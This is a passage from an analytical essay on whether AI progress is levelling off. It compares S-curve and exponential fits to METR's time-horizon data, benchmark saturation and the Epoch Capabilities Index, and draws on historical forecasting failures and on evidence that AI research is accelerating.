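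The semiconductor industry's joint roadmap was more cautious, but its figures were still much too high. The 1999 edition had clock speeds reaching 4.15 GHz in 2005, according to Design & Reuse. The 2001 edition raised this to 5.2 GHz and added figures of 6.7 GHz for 2007 and 11.5 GHz for 2010 (Kahng, 2002, *ITRS-2001 Overview*). These numbers were not pure predictions, because the roadmap was partly a list of targets for suppliers. The industry also recognised that clock speeds could no longer double with each generation of chips, but it still misjudged the size and timing of the slowdown.

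The speed of Intel's fastest desktop processor roughly doubled from 1.5 GHz in November 2000 to 3.06 GHz in November 2002, and the trend at that point showed no sign of levelling off. Over the next two years the top speed rose by only a quarter, to 3.8 GHz. In October 2004 Intel cancelled its planned 4 GHz chip, ending a 25-year run in which clock speeds had risen more than 750-fold, according to Gruener's *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*. The Register (2004) still predicted that Intel would probably pass 4 GHz in 2006. Intel did not release a desktop processor with a standard speed of 4 GHz until 2014.

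*The Future of Computing Performance* (National Research Council, 2011) explains that the main obstacle was power. Faster chips used more electricity and gave off more heat, until further increases in speed made little economic sense. Gelsinger's 2001 talk, which predicted 20 to 30 GHz, also projected power use that was "prohibitively large for any practical application". The problem could be predicted from the physics of the chip before it appeared in the clock-speed trend.

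Clock speed had also levelled off once before, in the mid-1980s. According to Gelsinger, it began to climb again after the industry switched to a different type of transistor, and in the 1990s it almost doubled every two years. An S-curve fitted during the first plateau would have matched the data well but put the ceiling far too low.

Growth in nuclear power also ended earlier than expected. In the mid-1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the world to have several thousand gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but it had only about 350. Growth slowed without reaching a physical limit, because demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis and reactors became slower and more expensive to build. American utilities cancelled more than 100 orders. Many of these reactors were still on order when the forecasts were made, so even firm plans were weak evidence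 of future growth.

People remember these cases for how wrong the forecasts were, so the cases can't show whether forecasters more often expect growth to level off too early or too late. They do suggest where to look for better evidence: how the cost of solar panels fell with production, how much power processors used, and, for reactors, construction costs and demand for electricity.

### When the ceiling can be calculated

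An epidemic is a rare case in which the mechanism is well enough understood to give a ceiling early on. The key number is R0, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. In the simplest model, in which everyone mixes at random and nobody changes their behaviour, the fraction z of the population that eventually catches the disease satisfies

z = 1 − exp(−R0·z)

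Suppose people stay infectious for five days on average and cases double every five days at first. The growth rate is 0.693/5, or 0.139 per day. In this model, R0 is 1 plus the product of the growth rate and the infectious period, which comes to about 1.69. Solving the equation gives z of about 0.69, so roughly 690,000 people in a city of a million would eventually catch the disease.

Early data help to find the ceiling of an epidemic, because the doubling time goes into the calculation. But the calculation also requires the infectious period, which doctors can measure in individual patients, and the size of the population. Even if the estimate of R0 is wrong, the number of people infected can't exceed the population of one million.

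Fitting an S-curve to case numbers ignores this knowledge. Sandberg and colleagues describe a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that predicted a total of 14.12 million Covid infections worldwide. By September 2021, when they were writing, the count was at least ten times as high. The simple model would have been inaccurate too, since people changed their behaviour and the virus came back in further waves, but it would not have put the ceiling at 0.2% of the world's population for a disease that spread so easily.

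Oil production is harder to forecast than an epidemic. The amount in the ground is finite, so production must peak eventually, but the amount worth extracting depends on prices and drilling methods. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American production would peak around 1970. It did, but shale drilling took it to new records almost half a century later. Hubbert also expected world production to peak between 1985 and 2000, but it kept rising, and repeated predictions of an imminent peak failed.

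It is harder still to predict where AI progress will level off. Forecasters know how data centres work and what they cost to build, as Astral Codex Ten points out, so they can estimate how long the present growth in computing power could continue. But they don't know how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data, or why larger models reliably get better. Without that knowledge, they can't calculate where AI progress will level off, as they can for an epidemic with the equation for z.

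## The dispute over whether measured AI capability is levelling off

Nobody can calculate a ceiling for AI, but if progress is levelling off, the measurements should show some slowing. Most of the dispute over whether they show it is about METR's time horizon, which has no maximum score. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, has no maximum either.

### How METR measures a time horizon

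METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years' experience, and times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can score. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful people's times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. Each AI model then attempts every task six times, with the same instructions and generally the same tools, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

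For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to its success rate at different task lengths:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β·(log h − log t)

Here p is the probability of success on a task of length t, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. If β = 1, the odds of success are h/t. A model with a two-hour horizon would then succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

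This logistic curve describes how a single model performs on tasks of different lengths. It is not an S-curve of progress over time, and it sets no upper limit on h.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, since AI is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, not the model's chance on each one. In METR's original estimates, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times start without any background knowledge of the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer, not by someone who already knows the code.

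### The trend, and why METR rejects an S-curve

METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against each leading model's release date and fits a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth. In January 2026 it enlarged its collection of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated the trend again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times:

| Models released since | Original 170 tasks | Enlarged set of 228 tasks |
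|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The second figure for 2019 reuses the original estimates for the three oldest models.) Growth was faster in the later periods with either set of tasks. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) had also found faster growth, with doubling times of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically.

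The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. For models released since 2023, the new task set shortened the doubling time by a fifth, mainly because it lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for recent models. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

METR says it doesn't fit an S-curve to the time horizons because it has seen no sign that their growth is slowing, and because early data can't determine a ceiling. The second point is also a reason to doubt confident exponential forecasts, since an S-curve with a distant ceiling would fit the same data.

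### The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted

Ge and colleagues disputed METR's first reason. METR had reported that its exponential explained 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and had compared it in detail only with a straight line and a hyperbola. But the horizons ranged from a few seconds to almost three hours, and over such a wide range a curve can fit very well overall and still miss a bend in the last year.

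They instead fitted a logistic curve, an S-curve with three adjustable numbers. They chose the values that minimised the average squared error in the horizon itself, measured in minutes. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

The comparison favours the S-curve because METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, not to the horizons in minutes. An error of a factor of two on GPT-4, whose horizon METR then put at 5.4 minutes, adds only 29 to the total squared error in minutes. An error of 10% on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, adds about 300. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-4 error would count about fifty times as much as the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max error. When the curves are fitted in minutes, the last few models therefore determine the result, and the first four years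 of data hardly matter.

In a rough reconstruction from METR's published horizons, nearly all of the exponential's squared error comes from the four newest models (o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max), which all did better than it predicted. The exponential therefore scored badly largely because recent growth had been faster than its seven-month doubling time implied, which is hardly evidence of levelling off. Fitting an exponential to horizons measured in minutes, as Ge and colleagues did with the S-curve, reduces its error from 340 to roughly 80. The S-curve still fits better, but it has an extra adjustable parameter, and its advantage depends on a handful of models from 2025.

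Ge and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say the comparison is unfair because the two methods minimise different errors, and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them. They also say that data alone can't rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau.

### A product of S-curves

The same paper offers a theory of why growth might look exponential before it stops. Suppose that capability is the product of several technologies, each following its own S-curve. When one technology flattens, the next is improving fast enough to keep the total growing. In the simplified version, k technologies have inflection points spaced α apart in time:

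f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time and σ is a logistic function with a ceiling of 1. Theorem 3.1 in the paper requires α to be at least 2 and divides the growth into three phases:

- Before x = 0, f grows roughly in proportion to exp(kx), which is exponential growth at rate k.
- Between the first and last inflection points, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²).
- After the last inflection point, f lies between 1/4 and 1, so it can grow at most fourfold from then on.

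The paper calls the middle phase "squared exponential growth", which might suggest that growth speeds up. In fact it slows down. The proportional growth rate is the slope of log f, which in this phase is

k − x/α

The proportional growth rate falls steadily along an S-curve. When several technologies' effects are multiplied together, their proportional growth rates add up, and each technology stops contributing to growth as it nears its ceiling. If three technologies at first give a doubling time of four months, it lengthens to about six months when the first has flattened and to about twelve when the second has, without getting shorter at any point.

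The measured doubling times did get shorter between 2019 and 2025, so the theorem's model does not describe what happened. Ge and colleagues fitted a somewhat different model to the data, however:

h = γ1 · b · (1 + γ2·r)

Here b is the S-curve for the base model, r is the S-curve for reasoning, and γ1 and γ2 are constants. For models that do not reason, r is zero and the bracket equals 1. Once reasoning appears, the bracket also starts to grow, so total growth can speed up for a while. The fitted model can therefore account for the shorter doubling times of 2024 and 2025. It puts the inflection point of the base model on 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning on 6 June 2026.

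The model with two S-curves has an average squared error of 204, compared with 2,875 when both S-curves are replaced with exponentials. This difference doesn't show much about which shape is right, because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to the success rates on individual tasks, then judged them by their errors in minutes. That mismatch is why the two exponentials did worse than METR's single exponential, which has an error of only 340. Two exponentials should never do worse than one, since setting γ2 close to zero turns the two-exponential model into a single exponential.

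### The models that came next

Ge and colleagues do not state the ceiling of their single S-curve, but it must be twice the curve's height at the inflection point in June 2025. METR's original estimates on either side of that date were 94 minutes for o3, released in April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. That implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

| Model | METR's estimate | Multiple of the implied ceiling |
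|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (the last in the fit) | 173 minutes | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 3.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week (40 hours) | 12 |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR published its estimate for the model in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint by Ge and colleagues. The horizon less than doubled in the seven months from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which looks like slowing, but the recent trend is much steeper once Claude Opus 4.5 is included, because its horizon was triple that of o3 after almost the same time. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 had a confidence interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes, though, so on its own it could not rule out a 200-minute ceiling.

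Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR measured it with the enlarged set of tasks, which had raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Raising the implied ceiling by the same percentage would give 310 minutes, still slightly below the interval's lower bound of 318 minutes. The February preprint's best-fitting ceiling was therefore too low by the end of that month.

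People who expected exponential growth to continue were surprised too. In January, Cotra extended the trend to predict a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By early March, Cotra thought that prediction was much too conservative. Cotra, who now works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the test has few very long tasks and the estimates of how long they take humans are often guesses.

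By then, the tests had become too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original calculation had mostly taken people eight hours or less. The enlarged set had 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For the next six months, the time-horizon chart could not show whether growth was continuing, speeding up or slowing down.

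On 20 November 2026, METR published a new assessment with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It found that the time horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

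Doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means growing tenfold in a year. This doubling time falls between METR's January estimates of 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023. The new figure comes from different tasks and models, so comparing it with those estimates can't show a change of pace. But it is well below the seven months of the original trend.

Under the two-part model of Ge and colleagues, the horizon also could not reach a week, at least without a further breakthrough. They say the model's projection stays close to METR's original trend until early July 2026. Doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes in February 2025 gives about five hours by that date. Both S-curves would then be past their inflection points, so each could at most double again, and the horizon could not rise above about 20 hours, or half a working week.

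Ge and colleagues predicted a plateau only if there were no breakthrough as large as reasoning, and they leave it to experts in the field to judge whether one is coming. But if continued growth counts as proof of a breakthrough, no measurement could count against the theory. To test it, someone would have to say in advance what would count as a breakthrough of that size.

Another, more specific reason to expect slower growth was the reliance on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results. Much of the recent improvement in programming and mathematics came from it, and companies could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of the total. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, written after the January update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing power. The November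 figure shows no clear sign of a slowdown yet, though the predicted period has another year to run.

### Tasks that need judgement

The November assessment also covered work that a computer can't easily score. METR asked models to design new AI tests for its researchers to use, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

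Models can perform poorly on these tasks and still be improving. On the test-design task, every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar", whereas METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal. That is progress, but two verbal ratings can't show how fast it is. METR included only a few judgement tasks and says this makes further improvement hard to predict.

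The levelling-off argument and the early-flaws argument tend to treat AI capability as one quantity. These results suggest that a forecast of how well AI will program may not apply to how well it will choose a research question. Some of the difference could come from training, because reinforcement learning needs a clear result to reward. Naam finds a related gap between benchmark forecasts and the work AI does inside companies.

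### Whether the time horizon is a reliable measure

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption in October with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used the same flexible curve for every model and estimated its shape from the data.

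The relationship was close to a straight line for most task lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that took people 3 minutes and tasks that took them 30 were about equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve was also better than METR's approach at predicting success on tasks left out of the fit, on all twelve measures they tried. The largest corrections were for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era.

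Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, and another of their results suggests that the trend is not just a product of this easy stretch. They estimated each AI model's general ability from its performance on all the tasks, without converting the estimate into a task length. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale. METR's figures may therefore be a better guide to overall ability than to the length of task an AI model can manage. Growth also continued well beyond 30 minutes, where the easy stretch could no longer contribute.

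The relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI could change again for longer tasks. If tasks of one to three days turned out to be about equally difficult for AI, a small improvement in ability could make the horizon jump suddenly. If difficulty rose unusually steeply instead, the horizon would seem to level off even though ability was still improving at the same rate. Nguyen and Fithian recommend checking for such a change whenever the tests include longer tasks.

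The human times are another source of error. METR treats each one as exact, although it typically comes from about four attempts, and for 29% of the tasks an expert estimated it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain. An error the size of the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%.

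The doubling time is more reliable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the growth rate, though an error that grows with task length would. For instance, METR might have given the hardest tasks to its best people, who would finish them faster than a typical expert. The long tasks would then look shorter than they should, and AI progress would be even faster than METR estimated. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

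### Why scores on a single benchmark flatten

People also look for levelling off in ordinary test scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, Claude 2 scored 35% in July 2023, Claude 3 Opus 47% in February 2024, o1-mini 60% in September 2024 and Grok 4 87% in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities over past year*. A model that scores 87% can gain at most 13 more points, so the next two years can't match the 52-point rise of the previous two. A logistic curve fits these scores well, but its ceiling is the test's maximum score.

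Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that a test can separate models only in the middle of its range. A bad model and a terrible one both score about 0%, just as the best models all score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by combining many tests. In simplified form, the score that the index expects a model to get on a test is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a·(C − D)))

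Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores on the test rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three together, using models scored on both easy and hard tests to put the tests on one scale. Harder tests can then measure capability after easier ones saturate.

The formula also shows why a flattening score is weak evidence that AI progress is slowing. If C rises by the same amount every year, the score on any one test follows a logistic curve. It rises fastest at 50%, when capability equals the difficulty of the test, and flattens near 100%. Suppose a model scores 87% and steady progress multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 5.5 a year. The score would be about 97% after one year and 99.5% after two. The yearly gain would fall from ten points to just over two, even though capability kept rising at the same rate.

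Record scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index show no sign of levelling off. According to Epoch AI, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. The new score was above the earlier trend, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly equalled it a week later.

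Capability may even be growing faster than before. METR found that progress on Anthropic's version of the index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). This estimate is very uncertain, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's help with research probably caused much of the acceleration, but outsiders can't easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

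An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no outside tools, although there was little early data to compare with. Progress in other fields may not have sped up.

### What a point on the index means

A more basic objection is that nobody knows whether equal gains in benchmark score represent equal amounts of progress. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026) that the scores may show only that one model is better than another, not by how much. If so, they can't show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

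The choice of scale can determine whether a graph bends. Steady exponential growth in the time horizon gets steeper when plotted in hours but is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A logistic curve has an inflection point on an ordinary scale, but on a logarithmic scale it has none and flattens throughout. Whether AI progress has passed its inflection point therefore depends partly on the scale used.

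This is less of a problem for the time horizon, because an hour of human work has a meaning outside the test, unlike a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An employer could notice a change from one-hour to two-hour tasks, even if that change is not always an equal step in difficulty.

Lewis's objection applies to claims of acceleration as much as to claims of slowing, so it weakens the 1.9-fold figure too. It matters much less for claims of a complete halt, because a ranking of models would be enough to show that new ones had stopped beating old ones on tests that still had room for higher scores. The newest models were still setting records in November 2026.

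## What to expect when the ceiling is unknown

The second premise of the levelling-off argument is that AI follows a single S-curve. In many other fields, engineers who had nearly exhausted one technique found another and kept making progress.

### Successive techniques

In 1939 a propeller-driven Messerschmitt reached 755 km/h, and the fastest propeller aircraft have gained little more than 100 km/h since. Jet engines then raised the official air speed record more than fourfold. The American SR-71 spy plane set the current record of 3,530 km/h in 1976, with engines that worked partly as ramjets, which use the aircraft's speed to compress incoming air. An S-curve fitted to the propeller records could have given roughly the right ceiling for propeller aircraft, but that ceiling would have been far too low for aircraft in general.

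Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons why the record stopped there: ramjets had reached their limit, and nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. The second is more convincing. The rocket-powered X-15 had already flown twice as fast in 1967, although it did not qualify for this record because a bomber carried it into the air. Few customers needed such speeds. Satellites took over much of the SR-71's work, and most airliners still cruise at about 900 km/h.

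Richard Foster, a McKinsey consultant, popularised the idea of successive S-curves in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). He plotted performance against the effort a company had put in, not against time. Near the top of the curve, each extra dollar buys little improvement, so a rival with a newer technique can overtake the company. Du Pont kept improving nylon cord for car tyres while Celanese won the market with polyester. Foster's choice of axis matters for AI because spending has grown so fast that performance can rise steadily from year to year even as each extra dollar buys less improvement.

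Clayton Christensen tested Foster's idea on computer disk drives in two papers published in 1992 and found that manufacturers disagreed about when a component had reached its limit. Some gave up early on ferrite heads, the parts that read and write data, while Hitachi and Fujitsu went on to get much higher recording densities from them. A forecast that a technique is nearly exhausted can fulfil itself, because companies that believe it stop investing. *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992) adds that newcomers had an advantage in redesigning the whole drive, but not in new components. The first small drives stored less than large ones, so they would have looked inferior on a chart of capacity, but makers of desktop computers wanted them for their size.

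In a 2005 study of 14 technologies from four industries, including lighting and computer printers, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis found that performance usually rose in irregular steps, staying flat for a long time, jumping, then going flat again. The curves of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once and sometimes not at all. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait and compared it with eight others, including Moore's law.

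If technologies often improve in steps, a year or two without progress is weak evidence that even a single technique has reached its ceiling. But another step is not guaranteed. The air speed record, for example, has not been broken in fifty years.

### The inputs to AI progress

In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that four drivers of AI progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computation at the time of use, and agent scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) points out that all four have kept working so far. Each grows at its own rate and could stop for its own reasons.

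In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, a month after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published OpenAI's. Loss falls over time on both. It follows an approximate law:

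loss = E + A·C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, the number of calculations in training, and E is the part of the text that no model could predict. A and α are constants. A 2022 study by DeepMind implies that α is about 0.15, so halving the part of the loss above E takes roughly a hundred times as much compute. Returns diminish steeply, but if compute quadruples every year, each halving takes a little over three years. The loss levels off towards E, but ability need not level off with it. Kaplan notes that loss also leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

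Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, according to outside estimates. Kaplan warns that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high, and says that most of the models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations.

The most obvious limit on compute is money. If compute quadruples each year while its price falls by a quarter, the cost of a training run triples each year, rising from $1 billion to $243 billion in five years. Revenue has so far grown faster than that. Todd (2026) finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' revenue, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. Eightfold growth can't last long, because OpenAI and Anthropic together reached annualised revenue of $100 billion by July, and three more years at that rate would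 take them to $51 trillion, more than two-fifths of the world's present economic output.

Better algorithms get more from the same compute. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss falls about threefold a year. Epoch AI later used benchmark scores instead and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Benchmark scores also reflect improvements in the later stages of training, which may explain part of the difference.

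"Effective compute" is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. With training compute growing fourfold a year, effective compute grows 12-fold or 24-fold a year, depending on which estimate of efficiency gains is right. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 44% of the growth in the first case and 56% in the second. Freezing the size of training runs would therefore roughly halve the growth rate if algorithms kept improving as fast as before. They might not, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, but calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

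When reinforcement learning uses only 1% of training compute, a company can increase it a hundredfold and only double the total bill. After that, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget. Redwood Research raises two other possible limits. Reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities that the pretrained model already had, in which case the gains could run out soon. Companies may also struggle to build enough new environments, the automatically scored tasks on which models practise.

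The computation used to run a model has no single growth rate, because users can choose how long the model reasons or how many attempts it makes. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, its charts showed accuracy rising roughly with the logarithm of this computation, so each further gain took several times as much computation as the last. A company pays for a training run once, but this computation adds a cost to every task, so using more of it makes sense only as long as a better answer is worth the extra cost.

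Companies might also slow down on purpose. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures as part of a proposal that AI companies adopt common limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If they did, capability could level off well below any technical ceiling.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the pace of algorithmic progress is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and possibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

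The 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability, which would make the later improvement look faster than it was.

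The result also depends on models that the public hasn't seen. Mowshowitz notes that, from public models alone, one could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos, the kind of step Sood and Tellis described, and no change in the underlying rate. Adding the newest internal models makes this harder to believe and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's own help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but calls this estimate very uncertain. Readers can't check the estimate because METR's reasons are redacted. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR takes no payment for such work, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and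 Huamani, 2026), but it relies on AI companies for access and free use of their models.

Doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling researchers' speed. Suppose, as Cotra (2026) does in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that compute and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To go from two units to four without faster growth in compute, algorithms have to contribute three. If algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, it rises only with the square root of the work, so tripling it takes nine times as much work. Allowing for other assumptions, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times.

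The figure today would have to be even higher, perhaps 10x, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12x. The close match is less impressive than it looks because Cotra's result depends heavily on assuming that researchers and computing power matter equally.

### The case for slowing

Cotra's calculation contains an argument for slower progress as well as one for faster progress. If good ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to speed up researchers by increasing amounts just to maintain the present pace. If AI stopped getting better at research, progress would fall back towards the old rate.

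This feedback loop is far too weak to sustain itself, according to Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, an essay published in September. It would have to be five to ten times stronger. In a simplified version, an improvement of size 1 helps AI to produce a further improvement of size r, then one of size r², and so on. As long as r is less than 1, these add up to

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

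A feedback loop sustains itself only if each round of improvement leads to another at least as large, so the ratio r between successive rounds must be at least 1. Naam estimates that r is between 0.1 and 0.2, in which case the loop adds only 11 to 25% to progress. At r = 1, the total gain has no limit.

Naam still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, so this isn't an argument that progress will level off. Naam also concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that "I could well be next." *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises the essay's other arguments: AI can automate only short pieces of research, keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power, and there was no sign of acceleration.

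METR's assessment, published six weeks later, is evidence against the last of these. The argument about resources has held up better. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but Smith reports that they found each unit of progress required more research spending than the one before. Rising costs stop progress only when companies can no longer pay them, and revenue is currently growing fast enough to cover a great deal of spending.

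The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to improve at AI research as it did at mathematics, where it went from failing at simple addition in 2023 to solving some of the hardest open problems in 2026. He expects this because researchers can check results in both fields, which lets models practise thousands of times. But a computer can often check a finished formal proof in minutes, whereas a new training method may need a large, expensive run to test whether it works at full scale. Patel's comparison is strong if small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones. Otherwise, AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for computing power, however clever they are.

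### The persistence rule

People who don't trust any of these models of AI progress can still use the persistence rule, also called Lindy's law, which makes predictions about a process of unknown cause using only how long it has lasted. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, illustrates it with geysers. A visitor who reads that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago shouldn't expect an eruption within the hour, but if it erupted ten minutes ago, another eruption soon is quite likely.

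The rule assumes that you are looking at the process at a random moment in its life. If it lasts for D years in total and has lasted T so far, the fraction T/D is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The process lasts more than another Y years if D is greater than T + Y, which means that T/D is less than T/(T + Y). The chance of that is T/(T + Y), so

chance of ending within Y years = Y / (T + Y)

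Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that the trend ends within another two years is 2/9, or 22%.

The chance reaches 50% when Y equals T, so the median remaining time is seven years. Alexander also says that a process will continue "on average" about as long as it already has, but that is true only of the median. The mean is infinite, because the formula leaves a small chance of extremely long durations. Squaring the survival chance, T/(T + Y), would make the mean seven years, but it would also reduce the median to 2.9 years and raise the chance of an end within two years to 1 − (7/9)², or 40%. We can't tell from the record of AI which version is right.

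The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a similar argument in *Nature* in 1993. He had seen the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and worked out a 50% chance that it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. The formula's 95% range is much less helpful, since for a seven-year-old trend it runs from about nine more weeks to 273 more years.

The choice of starting date changes the result a lot. The table counts in whole years, as Alexander does.

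| Trend dated from | Age in years (and median time left) | Chance of ending within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when neural networks began winning image-recognition contests | 14 | 7% | 13% | 26% |
| 2019, Alexander's date | 7 | 13% | 22% | 42% |
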